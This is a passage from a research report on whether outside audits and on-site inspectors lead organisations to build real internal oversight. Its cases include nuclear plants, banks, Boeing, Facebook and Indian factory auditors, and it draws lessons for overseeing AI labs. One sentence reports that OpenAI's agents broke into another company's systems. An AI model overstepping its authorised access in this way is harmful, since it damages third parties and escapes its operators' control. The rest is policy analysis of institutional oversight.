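Companies would prefer to make their records harmless in a simpler way, by stopping the government from using them. By the end of 1996 at least 18 American states had created a legal privilege for environmental audits, according to Arlen and Kraakman. In general, neither the government nor anyone suing the company could obtain the audit report or use it as evidence if the company had promptly reported and corrected what it found. The privilege could extend to notes and photographs.

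In the model, setting R to zero raises monitoring from 0.30 to 0.70. Even if losing the company's files made the auditor worse at finding missed faults, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.2, monitoring would be 0.52, still higher than without an audit.

Arlen and Kraakman nevertheless think that privilege is usually inferior to a well-designed system of credit, mainly because privilege protects guilty employees as well as the company. The government can't use the audit to build a case against those employees, so employees have less reason to obey the law. The model leaves out this effect because it holds the chance of a fault fixed. The government also has to spend money discovering what the company already knows. And a privilege for audits gives companies no positive reason to conduct them, but makes companies favour audits over other kinds of monitoring that might work better.

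EPA opposes the state privileges too, mainly because they hide evidence of serious violations from investigators and people who may have been harmed. It noted in 2000 that federal courts had unanimously refused to recognise such a privilege in government investigations. As a compromise, its policy since 1986 has been not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations, though it may request them when it has independent evidence of a violation. Companies have to trust the agency to keep to this policy because, unlike a privilege, it isn't law.

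Since the Supreme Court's *Upjohn* decision in 1981, American companies have also been able to keep confidential much of what employees tell company lawyers so that the lawyers can give legal advice. The protection covers the conversation but not the facts, so an engineer who told a lawyer about a dangerous test result can still be made to testify about the result. A lab might ask its lawyers to commission safety reviews to get this protection. The lawyers would then want as few people as possible to see the findings, which might exclude the engineers who need to fix the problem.

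Secrecy is a particular problem for controls audits like those under Sarbanes-Oxley, because an auditor can't judge an internal monitor whose reports she isn't allowed to read. A company that shows a privileged document to the government usually loses the privilege, so a lab's lawyers may advise it to show the auditor nothing.

A narrower protection, which Arlen considered in 1994, would avoid much of this. The government could read the company's findings and use them against individuals, but not against the company. A lab that expected to lose a month's revenue for each fault it found might still decide that faults weren't worth finding.

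## Permanent inspectors at nuclear plants, banks and aircraft makers

A company can hide its internal findings more easily from an auditor who visits once a year than from an official who works in the building. American regulators keep officials permanently at nuclear plants and large banks, and some proposals for AI labs would similarly place outside evaluators inside the company. If outside scrutiny leads organisations to check themselves, the effect should be strongest where the scrutiny is constant. At aircraft makers, by contrast, the government lets some of the company's own employees do much of the official checking.

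### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

A resident inspector is a government official whose permanent post is at the site they inspect. In 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had about 150, with at least two at every nuclear power plant and a few at fuel factories and construction sites.

The American inspectors start their day in the control room, where they ask the operators about the state of the reactor. They then attend the plant's "plan of the day" meeting and report to their regional office, according to slides on the website of NRA, Japan's nuclear regulator. Later they might watch a repair, tour part of the plant, or talk to an employee who is worried about safety. They also read the plant's records of its own faults and check that it has fixed them. This last task is close to a controls audit, because it tests the plant's system for finding and correcting problems.

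Specialists from other offices help with the inspections. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025), a manual that took effect that July, puts the routine workload at about 33 inspection procedures per plant each year. Before the 2026 cuts, these routine inspections took 2,012 hours a year at each site, according to a commissioner's NRC voting record. That is about 39 hours a week, or one full-time job, at a site with hundreds of employees, so even permanent inspectors can check only a small sample of what happens.

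Inspectors who spend years with the same people may become reluctant to criticise them. The NRC therefore moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most, discourages them from joining employees' social activities, and makes them disclose any earlier relationships with people at the plant.

Inside the plant, the residents deal with a licensing or regulatory affairs department, a typical counterpart unit, and with a quality assurance department. The quality assurance department exists because federal rules adopted in 1970 require it. Under those rules, the people who check quality must have enough authority to identify problems and enough independence from cost and schedule pressures. The rules also require regular internal audits by staff who aren't responsible for the work under review.

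Resident inspectors can't have caused this internal oversight, because they arrived later. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* dates the first trial to 1974 and the decision to adopt the programme to 1977. Twenty inspectors moved to plants in 1978, and every operating site had one by 1981. The inspectors could still have improved the quality departments, since staff who know an inspector will read their reports the next day have a reason to write them carefully.

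### How well the plants check themselves

Most of the evidence that these departments work is indirect. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning produced few findings because the plants had largely taken control of those areas (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). But an NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant. Both could be right, because a plant's own staff can find most of its faults and still miss a few serious ones.

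Plant owners also have reasons other than inspection to avoid faults. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that after utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies operating in competitive electricity markets, safety at those reactors improved relative to the ones utilities kept. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner has a commercial interest in preventing faults, at least those that stop it running.

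A recent change may help show how much the plants' own checking depends on the government's. In March 2026 the NRC approved a smaller inspection programme. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says this and related changes reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, which would leave about 1,250 hours a year at a typical site. A 175-hour engineering inspection now happens every three years instead of annually, according to NRC slides. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports a 50 per cent cut in security inspections. By 2028 the NRC will also stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' guards and will instead watch the plants run them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

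If inspection complements internal oversight, plants should now start to do less checking of their own, and if it is a substitute, they should do more. Because the cut applies to every plant at about the same time, researchers could compare different kinds of checking within a plant, but not plants that lost inspection with plants that kept it. The proposal that Nilsen described would have cut inspection of emergency preparedness by 56 per cent and of reactor safety procedures by 30 per cent. If plants then reduced their own audits of emergency planning more than their audits of reactor safety, that would be decent evidence that inspection had been keeping those audits going.

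It wouldn't be conclusive, because the NRC cut most where it thought the plants were already doing well. The agency also lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, and it has proposed changes to the quality assurance rules, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains. A plant that shrinks its quality department in 2027 might be responding to weaker rules or to less experienced inspectors.

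### An inspectorate built by the industry

In December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The main study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes people on loan from other utilities, watches operators and maintenance crews at work and then reports privately to the utility's chief executive. INPO also grades the plants. Rees describes how it announced the grades at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, where anyone with a bad plant had to face his peers.

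INPO is voluntary audit, not internal oversight, because it is outside any single utility. But the utilities set it up to police themselves without being ordered to, so its origins are relevant to induced oversight.

Government audit alone hadn't led the utilities to create a body like INPO, though federal inspectors had been visiting nuclear plants for about two decades. Shared liability hadn't been enough either. Since 1975, federal law had made the owner of each large reactor liable for up to $5 million after a serious accident at any other, but four years passed without such a body. The sum was also very small compared with the cost of cleaning up Three Mile Island, about $1 billion.

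The accident showed the utilities that they shared a much larger risk. Another meltdown anywhere might turn the public against nuclear power and close every plant, which is why Rees calls the utilities hostages of each other. The accident also showed how badly they shared information. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, much as one later did at Three Mile Island, but the operators there never got a useful warning.

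The utilities also expected much stricter regulation. They were already planning INPO when a presidential commission under John Kemeny recommended in October 1979 that the industry set and police its own standards. The accident was therefore probably the main cause, and the prospect of more government control added urgency. That gives some support to the idea that fear of outsiders leads to self-policing, but the utilities feared future regulation and had been quite comfortable with the existing inspections.

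Government audit seems to have mattered more to INPO's power than to its creation. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner did little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. According to Rees, utilities listened to INPO partly because the NRC might act if they didn't.

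INPO also avoids the problem of incriminating records by keeping its reports confidential. It has shared them with the NRC on condition that the NRC doesn't publish them, and in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them from a campaign group. Confidentiality makes utilities more willing to be frank, but the public has to take the quality of the inspections largely on trust.

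### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

By 2002 Davis-Besse had resident inspectors, a quality assurance department and regular visits from INPO. That March, workers found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, had kept the rest of the water from bursting out.

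There had been warning signs for years. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters on the plant's radiation monitors so quickly that workers had to replace them every few days instead of every month. Staff had also failed to clean all the deposits off the lid. Yet after a refuelling shutdown in 2000, the company's own quality auditors praised the engineers for cleaning the lid thoroughly.

NRC inquiries found that its own inspectors at the plant had come across evidence of the deposits in 2000 but hadn't recognised its importance. In 2001 the NRC asked operators of plants at risk of similar cracks to check for them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let it run the reactor until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced this decision. In 2006 FirstEnergy's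 nuclear subsidiary admitted that its employees had made false statements to the NRC and agreed to pay $28 million.

The quality department had staff, access and, on paper, independence, but it failed to find the problem. Two sets of monitors are much less useful when both rely on the same reports, which may be partly why the resident inspectors didn't make up for this failure. They saw much the same paperwork as the quality auditors and had no special training in boric acid corrosion.

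### Examiners inside banks

America's largest banks also have government officials on their premises. They are examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, and from the Federal Reserve. They spend much of their week reading the same reports as the bank's managers and directors. If a trading desk has exceeded its risk limit, they ask the risk department who approved it. They meet the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit, and join colleagues in closer examinations of particular areas, such as a sample of property loans or the model the bank uses to predict losses. When they find a weakness, they send the bank a formal demand to correct it.

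Risk management and internal audit, the second and third of the three lines, are therefore the examiners' main sources of information. They are also oversight that the government ordered. In 2014 the OCC adopted standards requiring banks with at least $50 billion in assets to keep both functions independent of the business units and give them direct access to the board. Large banks usually also have a regulatory relations office that tracks the examiners' requests and the deadlines for answering them.

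The evidence for the value of these units is better for banks than for nuclear plants. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score included whether the company had a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Companies with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. Cautious boards may both appoint strong risk officers and avoid bad loans, so the officers may not explain the whole difference. The study also doesn't show that examiners strengthened the risk departments.

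Two other studies tested how supervision affects banks. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, 2021) examines a staff shortage at the federal agency that supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly lent for housing. In 1983 the agency moved one of its district offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of the 48 supervisory staff agreed to move, and examinations in the district, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, fell by about a third in the following year. The lenders there hadn't caused the shortage, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare them with lenders in other districts, before and after the move.

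The lenders that lost their examiners grew faster, made riskier loans and relied more on low-quality capital. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more. The failures are harder to interpret than the earlier lending, because oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s and hurt several of the same states. Still, the study is strong evidence that examination had been restraining risk, even though the examiners only visited the lenders and were not permanently stationed there.

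*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks that get different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. The Fed supervises banks through 12 districts, and records of supervisors' hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for their size and complexity. A bank might rank among the top five in a district with few big banks, while an almost identical one in New York ranks far lower. The paper matches top-five banks with similar lower-ranked banks in other districts. The top-five banks had less risky loans and more stable results, and suffered less when the industry did badly, but they didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

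Both studies measured risk but didn't count internal monitors. A bank could take less risk because examiners persuaded it to strengthen its risk department, or because they told the chief executive to stop lending to casinos. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with data on the risk department's size and budget before and after a change in supervision. Examiners already collect much of this information, but it is confidential.

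### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a dedicated team of Federal Reserve supervisors, a risk department and an internal audit function when it collapsed in March 2023. Customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion in one day. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found failures by both the bank and its supervisors. The bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. Its models had shown that rising interest rates would push it past its own risk limits, and in April 2022 it responded by changing an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits there. This lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. A risk department that can be persuaded to make such a change is in one respect worse than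 none, because it gives the board a reassuring number.

In May 2022 the supervisors formally criticised the bank's board oversight, risk management programme and internal audit. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. But the supervisors had rated its management satisfactory for years while it was growing, and they were slow to make it fix the problems. In August 2022 they began preparing a memorandum of understanding, which the Federal Reserve counts as only an informal enforcement action, and the bank collapsed before they issued it.

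An audit that finds weak internal oversight therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen it. In the model of a single fault, a firm monitors more only if the auditor's discovery of the fault would harm it enough, and an open finding seems to have done Silicon Valley Bank very little harm.

### Boeing employees who act for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must decide whether a new aircraft design meets the safety rules, and whether each finished aircraft matches the design. It has too few engineers to do all this itself, so it authorizes the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work. At the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, about 1,500 people at Boeing had this authority, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff.

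An engineer in this position might work on a design for Boeing on Monday, then on Tuesday certify on the FAA's behalf that a colleague's part of the design meets the rules. Boeing pays her for both days. Internal oversight here replaces external audit, whereas at a bank it is supposed to respond to the external audit. The FAA becomes something like the GAO after 1950, reviewing other people's checks instead of doing its own.

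Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transport committee's inquiry, published in 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when this system activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

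A 2016 survey by Boeing suggests why employees with delegated authority might keep quiet. Of those who responded, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. They had access that outside auditors usually lack, but little independence from the managers who decided on their careers.

In December 2020, Congress tried to protect the Boeing employees who held delegated authority from the FAA. It passed a law that gave the agency a say in who could hold that authority and prohibited the company from interfering with their work. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit these employees worked in, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against them. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's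 safety culture.

By then a panel had blown out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The accident, on 5 January 2024, was caused by a mistake in production, not design. Workers had removed the panel, which filled an unused doorway, to allow a repair, and then put it back without its four bolts. Because nobody had recorded the removal, no quality inspector was called to check the work. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It also criticised the FAA, whose audits had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with the same kind of record.

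Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told Congress in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The FAA put more of its own inspectors in the factories. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve an aircraft that didn't meet the standards so that it could be delivered on time. The unit member had refused at first, which is some evidence of independence. Later that month the FAA began to let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks.

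The case for delegation is reasonable. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than any official could, and flying became much safer during decades in which the FAA relied on them. Replacing them would also be expensive, because the government would have to hire and keep hundreds of specialists whom Boeing would like to employ. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, probably a worse one given what labs pay. But the Boeing inquiries suggest that a company's own monitors need an outsider who sometimes repeats their work and can protect them when they say no.

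### Which industries AI resembles

Industries differ a lot in whether officials, private auditors or a company's own staff do the checking. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine cases in *Public vs Private Bodies* to see why. Three covered cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids. The other six covered aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings of securities, and large online platforms.

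They rated each case as low, medium or high on several conditions. Officials did more of the auditing where an accident could seriously harm outsiders, where the risks were poorly understood, where a company's claims were expensive to verify, and where the auditor would see sensitive information. Officials also did more where there were only a few companies, because they could keep up with the work. Private auditors did more where there were many products and less danger, as with radio devices, which are too numerous for officials to test them all and rarely kill anyone when faulty.

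If low counts as 1 and high as 3, cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66 and aircraft certification 2.43, while company accounts and radio devices averaged 1.43. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could need public auditors more than nuclear plants do or less than power grids do. The range is wide because nobody could say in 2024 how much harm AI might do to outsiders. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems, which makes the lower figures harder to defend.

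Stein and colleagues conclude that, if AI's risks are comparable to those of nuclear energy or aviation, officials or experts they appoint should audit the labs directly. They estimate that a large country might need hundreds of public employees for this.

Their method can't show that such an arrangement would work, because they recorded who does the auditing in each industry but didn't measure how well it goes. They have to assume that existing arrangements are roughly sensible. They also rate aircraft certification as having a lot of government involvement, although Boeing's employees do much of the checking. They don't include bank examiners or the resident safety inspectors at nuclear reactors, who are the closest examples of officials who stay on site.

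For AI, they would divide the work. Officials would be directly involved in the most sensitive model tests, such as those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could examine a lab's governance and security, because the methods are better established. This is a sensible use of scarce officials, but governance audits are the most likely to affect a lab's internal oversight because they examine its risk management. The people judging a lab's monitors would therefore mostly be private auditors, possibly chosen and paid by the lab.

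## Internal oversight that exists only on paper

Silicon Valley Bank's risk department and the quality auditors at Davis-Besse failed, but they did do some checking. An organisation can also set up a unit mainly because outsiders expect one. Symbolic oversight is internal oversight that looks like a check but doesn't affect decisions. Audits can produce a lot of it, because an auditor can much more easily see that a unit exists than whether anyone listens to it.

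### Structure kept apart from the work

The best-known explanation comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argued that organisations adopt the departments, professions and procedures that people around them regard as proper. A safety department makes a company look responsible and gives it something to point to if a court asks whether it was negligent, even if the department makes nothing safer.

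But general rules often fit the work badly. Enforcing them strictly would harm the work, while openly ignoring them would deprive the organisation of the legitimacy it wanted. Meyer and Rowan thought that many organisations escape this problem by "decoupling", or keeping the official structure but letting staff do the work as they see fit. Managers then have a reason to avoid close inspection, which would document the gap between the rules and the work. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, and that inspection itself becomes ceremonial.

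Internal oversight can exist only on paper without anyone lying. Employees assume their colleagues are acting in good faith, and often work hard to sort out problems informally. Meyer and Rowan thought this could even be the most reasonable way to get good work out of people whose official rules make little sense.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where output is hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car, but it is harder to show that a school has produced a bad graduate. A frontier AI lab has both kinds of output. Customers soon notice if a model writes bad code, but they can't tell how carefully the lab tested it for dangerous abilities. The theory suggests that a lab's safety procedures will be more loosely tied to its daily work than its sales targets are. Meyer and Rowan gave examples of decoupling but did not test for it, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

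### Offices that answered a vague law

Much of the evidence comes from American employers' response to civil rights law. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarising a 1992 study by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, explains that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't clearly define it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. Edelman argued that the law was vague, dealt more with procedures than with results, and was weakly enforced. An employer could therefore show good faith by opening an equal opportunity office, without necessarily hiring or promoting different people.

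In Edelman's survey, the average corporate affirmative action office had fewer than two employees, while the average one in a public agency had more than seven.

Employers also created grievance procedures, which let staff complain without going to court. Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande interviewed the people who handled these complaints and found that the handlers tended to treat alleged discrimination as a personality clash or poor management. An employee might get a transfer or an apology, which could be worth having. But the employer would record a quarrel between two people, and nobody would learn that a department had a pattern of discrimination.

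Courts then began to accept the new structures as evidence that employers were obeying the law, as Edelman argues in *Working Law* (2016). She and several colleagues had analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to an employer's procedures without asking whether they worked. In effect, the courts took their standard from the employers they were supposed to judge. An AI auditor could easily do the same if the only detailed safety standard available is the one the lab wrote.

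*The Strength of a Weak State* (Dobbin and Sutton, 1998) provides the best count of the new offices, from a survey of 279 employers in California, New Jersey and Virginia. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, the share of employers with a personnel office doubled to 70 per cent, and the share with a health and safety office doubled to over 30 per cent. Equal opportunity units or officers first appeared in the sample in 1968, and 40 per cent of employers had them by 1985. None of the new federal laws on discrimination, safety and pensions required employers to set up these offices.

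Dobbin and Sutton's estimates imply that a bank with no legal office and no labour lawyer on retainer was about seven times as likely to create an equal opportunity unit in a given year between 1972 and 1980 as in one between 1961 and 1971. Labour relations offices, which no new law encouraged, showed no general rise. That makes it less likely that employers were simply becoming more bureaucratic.

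This is among the strongest evidence from any industry that outside pressure leads organisations to create internal units that nobody ordered. But only part of that pressure came from audits. Federal officials inspected workplaces and reviewed contractors' hiring, while discrimination lawsuits rose from several hundred a year in the early 1970s to more than 5,000 in the late 1970s. Management journals published advice to executives that an office would help them in court. The survey also relied on employers recalling in 1985 what they had set up as far back as 1955, and those with personnel offices were probably more likely to reply.

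The offices kept spreading after federal enforcement weakened. From 1981 the Reagan administration halved the staff of the agency that oversaw affirmative action and cut back workplace inspections, but employers kept creating equal opportunity units at about the same rate. Dobbin and Sutton attribute this to personnel managers, who had begun to promote the offices as good for business. The managers recast equal opportunity as "diversity", which they said would bring new ideas, and argued that safety programmes would make workers more loyal.

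Audit may therefore leave behind units that survive without it, but a unit that justifies its budget by promising higher productivity may be reluctant to tell managers that they are breaking the law. Some of the safety offices also seem to have shielded their companies from inspectors. A 1975 compliance manual recommended that the company's safety engineer guide visiting inspectors, and Dobbin and Sutton note that he could draw their attention to major innovations and away from minor violations.

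In 2006, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined whether the offices changed who got hired or promoted, which neither Edelman's survey nor Dobbin and Sutton's shows. They used data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Workplaces that made a staff member or committee responsible for diversity went on to have more white women, black women and black men in management. Diversity training did much less. Some programmes also worked better at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules. So even small offices created largely for show sometimes made a difference, and outside oversight seems to have made some of their work more effective.

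### Leniency for programmes that nobody has tested

Arlen and Kraakman's proposal to reduce penalties for firms that monitor themselves works only if someone can recognise good monitoring. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, doubts that the American legal system can. In areas including pollution, employment, securities and health care, a company can reduce or avoid liability by showing that it has an "effective" compliance structure. Krawiec found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they don't. If judges can't tell a good programme from a cheaper imitation, a company that mainly wants the lower penalty will choose the cheaper one.

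Compliance failures remained common even though companies spent heavily on compliance programmes. *Cadillac Compliance Breakdown* cites a 2011 survey in which multinational companies spent an average of $3.5 million a year on compliance, and a 2016 article that describes firms hiring hundreds or even thousands of compliance officers at a time.

That doesn't show the money was wasted, because there might have been more failures without it. Companies also tend to hire compliance officers after a scandal, so the firms with the most officers may have had the worst problems to begin with. Krawiec's stronger point is that the law gave credit for these programmes before anyone knew whether they worked.

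### Effort that the overseer can't see

An organisation that wants to do good work can still do too much paperwork. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models a government agency that proposes a regulation and an overseer, such as a court, that can only accept or reject it. The regulation's quality, f(v, h), rises with visible effort v, such as holding hearings and compiling a long record, and with hidden effort h, such as careful scientific analysis that a judge can't assess. Both sides want high quality, but the agency alone bears the cost of the effort, c(v + h), and each extra unit of effort adds more to that cost than the last.

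The overseer sees v, works out how much hidden effort the agency would choose to go with it, and accepts the regulation if the expected quality is high enough. For any given v, the agency adds hidden effort until

extra quality from a little more h = c′(v + h),

where c′ is the cost of a little more effort. If the overseer makes the agency raise v, the agency is already busier, so another hour of hidden effort costs more and the agency does less of it.

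For example, suppose f = 4√v + 4√h and c = (v + h)²/2. An agency with no overseer would set both kinds of effort at 1 and produce a regulation of quality 8. If an overseer accepts nothing below about 9.06, the agency raises v to 2.56 and cuts h to 0.44. Total effort rises from 2 to 3 and the regulation improves, but the same effort split evenly would have produced a quality of 9.80.

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson show that this holds whenever the overseer's demands change what the agency does without making it give up. Oversight improves the regulation, but the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest. If the overseer demands still more, the agency may stop proposing regulations, even when some mix of effort would have left both sides better off.

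In a company, visible effort might be written policies, training records and risk committee minutes, while hidden effort might be the afternoon an engineer spends on a test result that looks slightly wrong. A government auditor who checks the policies and minutes could cause a lab to expand its compliance team while its engineers spend less time on odd results. The product might still be safer overall, as in the model, so some symbolic oversight could be acceptable.

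The model fits a company only loosely, mainly because the agency in it does hidden work out of concern for the quality of the regulation. A company that cares much more about revenue than about its users' privacy might do almost no hidden work on privacy, and an auditor who assumed otherwise would approve a bad product. Most company auditors also can't block a product. They can report a problem or help someone impose a fine later, so the model describes a licensing authority better than an auditor.

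The agency in the model also has no wish to hide anything. It could win approval with less effort if the overseer could see everything it did, so Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson recommend more expert overseers and easier ways to disclose information, rather than compulsory disclosure. They note that this result may not hold when the two sides share no interests. A company that fears what its records would reveal may well have to be forced to disclose them.

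Oversight work that auditors can see sometimes makes the work they can't see more productive. If this effect is strong enough, demanding more visible work also produces more hidden work. An incident log might have this effect if engineers learn from it that the same fault has appeared in three products, but a certificate that everyone has completed a training course probably won't.

### Facebook under two orders

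Facebook is a good test because the US government ordered it to build internal oversight and hire an outside auditor, and then had to try again. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. A settlement that became final in 2012 required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme for 20 years and put specific employees in charge of it. An outside assessor had to examine the programme every two years. Facebook chose the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for its work.

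In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz app to collect data from Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook then also let apps read information about users' friends. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. Facebook knew about the transfer by December 2015, when the *Guardian* reported it.

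PwC nevertheless concluded in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. It had reached the same conclusion for the previous two years, when Kogan collected the data.

PwC may have done what it was hired to do. It tested controls that Facebook had described and relied heavily on statements by Facebook's managers. Facebook had a rule against passing on users' data, and the app had collected friends' data through a feature that Facebook offered to developers. An assessor could confirm that the listed controls were operating without asking whether they were enough to stop developers from misusing the data.

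An earlier assessment did find a related weakness. In November 2018 the *New York Times* reported that PwC had found in 2013 only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether some partners that made phones and other devices followed its data policies. The published version of the assessment omitted this finding. The FTC had received the full version but took no public action over the finding at the time, and PwC's report of the problem apparently made little difference.

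In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating the first order. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a second order, which took effect in April 2020. It requires an independent privacy committee of the board and compliance officers whom only that committee can remove. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and can face personal penalties if they knowingly certify falsely. The company must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. The assessor must gather evidence independently and may not rely mainly on what managers say.

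These terms address most of the obvious faults in the first order. Two of the five FTC commissioners still voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the business model that rewarded Facebook for collecting so much data.

Meta, formerly Facebook, says its staff working mainly on privacy grew from a few hundred at the end of 2019 to more than 3,000 at the end of 2023. The order didn't set a staffing number, so the company may have chosen to build some of this oversight. But the count is Meta's own, and European privacy regulators were also fining it heavily in those years.

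It is less clear what these people changed. In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, broad and significant enough to pose substantial risks to the public. The agency also accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids, and proposed further restrictions. Meta disputed the accusations and fought the proposal in court. The new assessor's findings were at least an improvement on the two clean reports before 2018.

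In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to have AI carry out up to 90 per cent of its risk reviews of product changes. This could give human reviewers more time for difficult cases, or turn the review into a form that a product team fills in before launch. Meta publicises its spending on privacy and the size of its privacy staff, but there is little public evidence of how often a reviewer has stopped a launch.

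### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Facebook's choice of its own assessor may have mattered, but nobody can rerun those years with a different one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a similar experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In 2009 and 2010 the researchers changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

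Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions.

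The experiment is excellent evidence that the terms on which auditors work can change what they report and what companies then do. It doesn't show which changes to those terms mattered most, because the new rules were introduced together. It also concerned emissions, which a second person can measure again a week later, and that kind of check is harder to arrange for a lab's risk management. And it didn't measure internal oversight, since a plant could cut its emissions by switching on a filter it already owned.

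In a related experiment, the same team had the regulator inspect some plants more than twice as often. Average emissions hardly fell, partly because many of the extra visits went to plants that were not extreme polluters. Accurate reports about the worst plants seem to have been more useful than extra visits chosen at random. This is a reason to worry about relying on auditors chosen by the AI labs they audit.

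### Privacy officers who gained influence

An office that a company created mostly for show may not stay that way. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States and later in Germany, France, Spain and Britain. *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) reported that American and German officers had the most influence. They dealt with senior managers and took part early in product design, while officers in France and Spain tended to spend more of their time on paperwork for the regulator. Bamberger and Mulligan, like many others, had expected privacy protection to be weaker in the United States, where the law looked vague and full of gaps.

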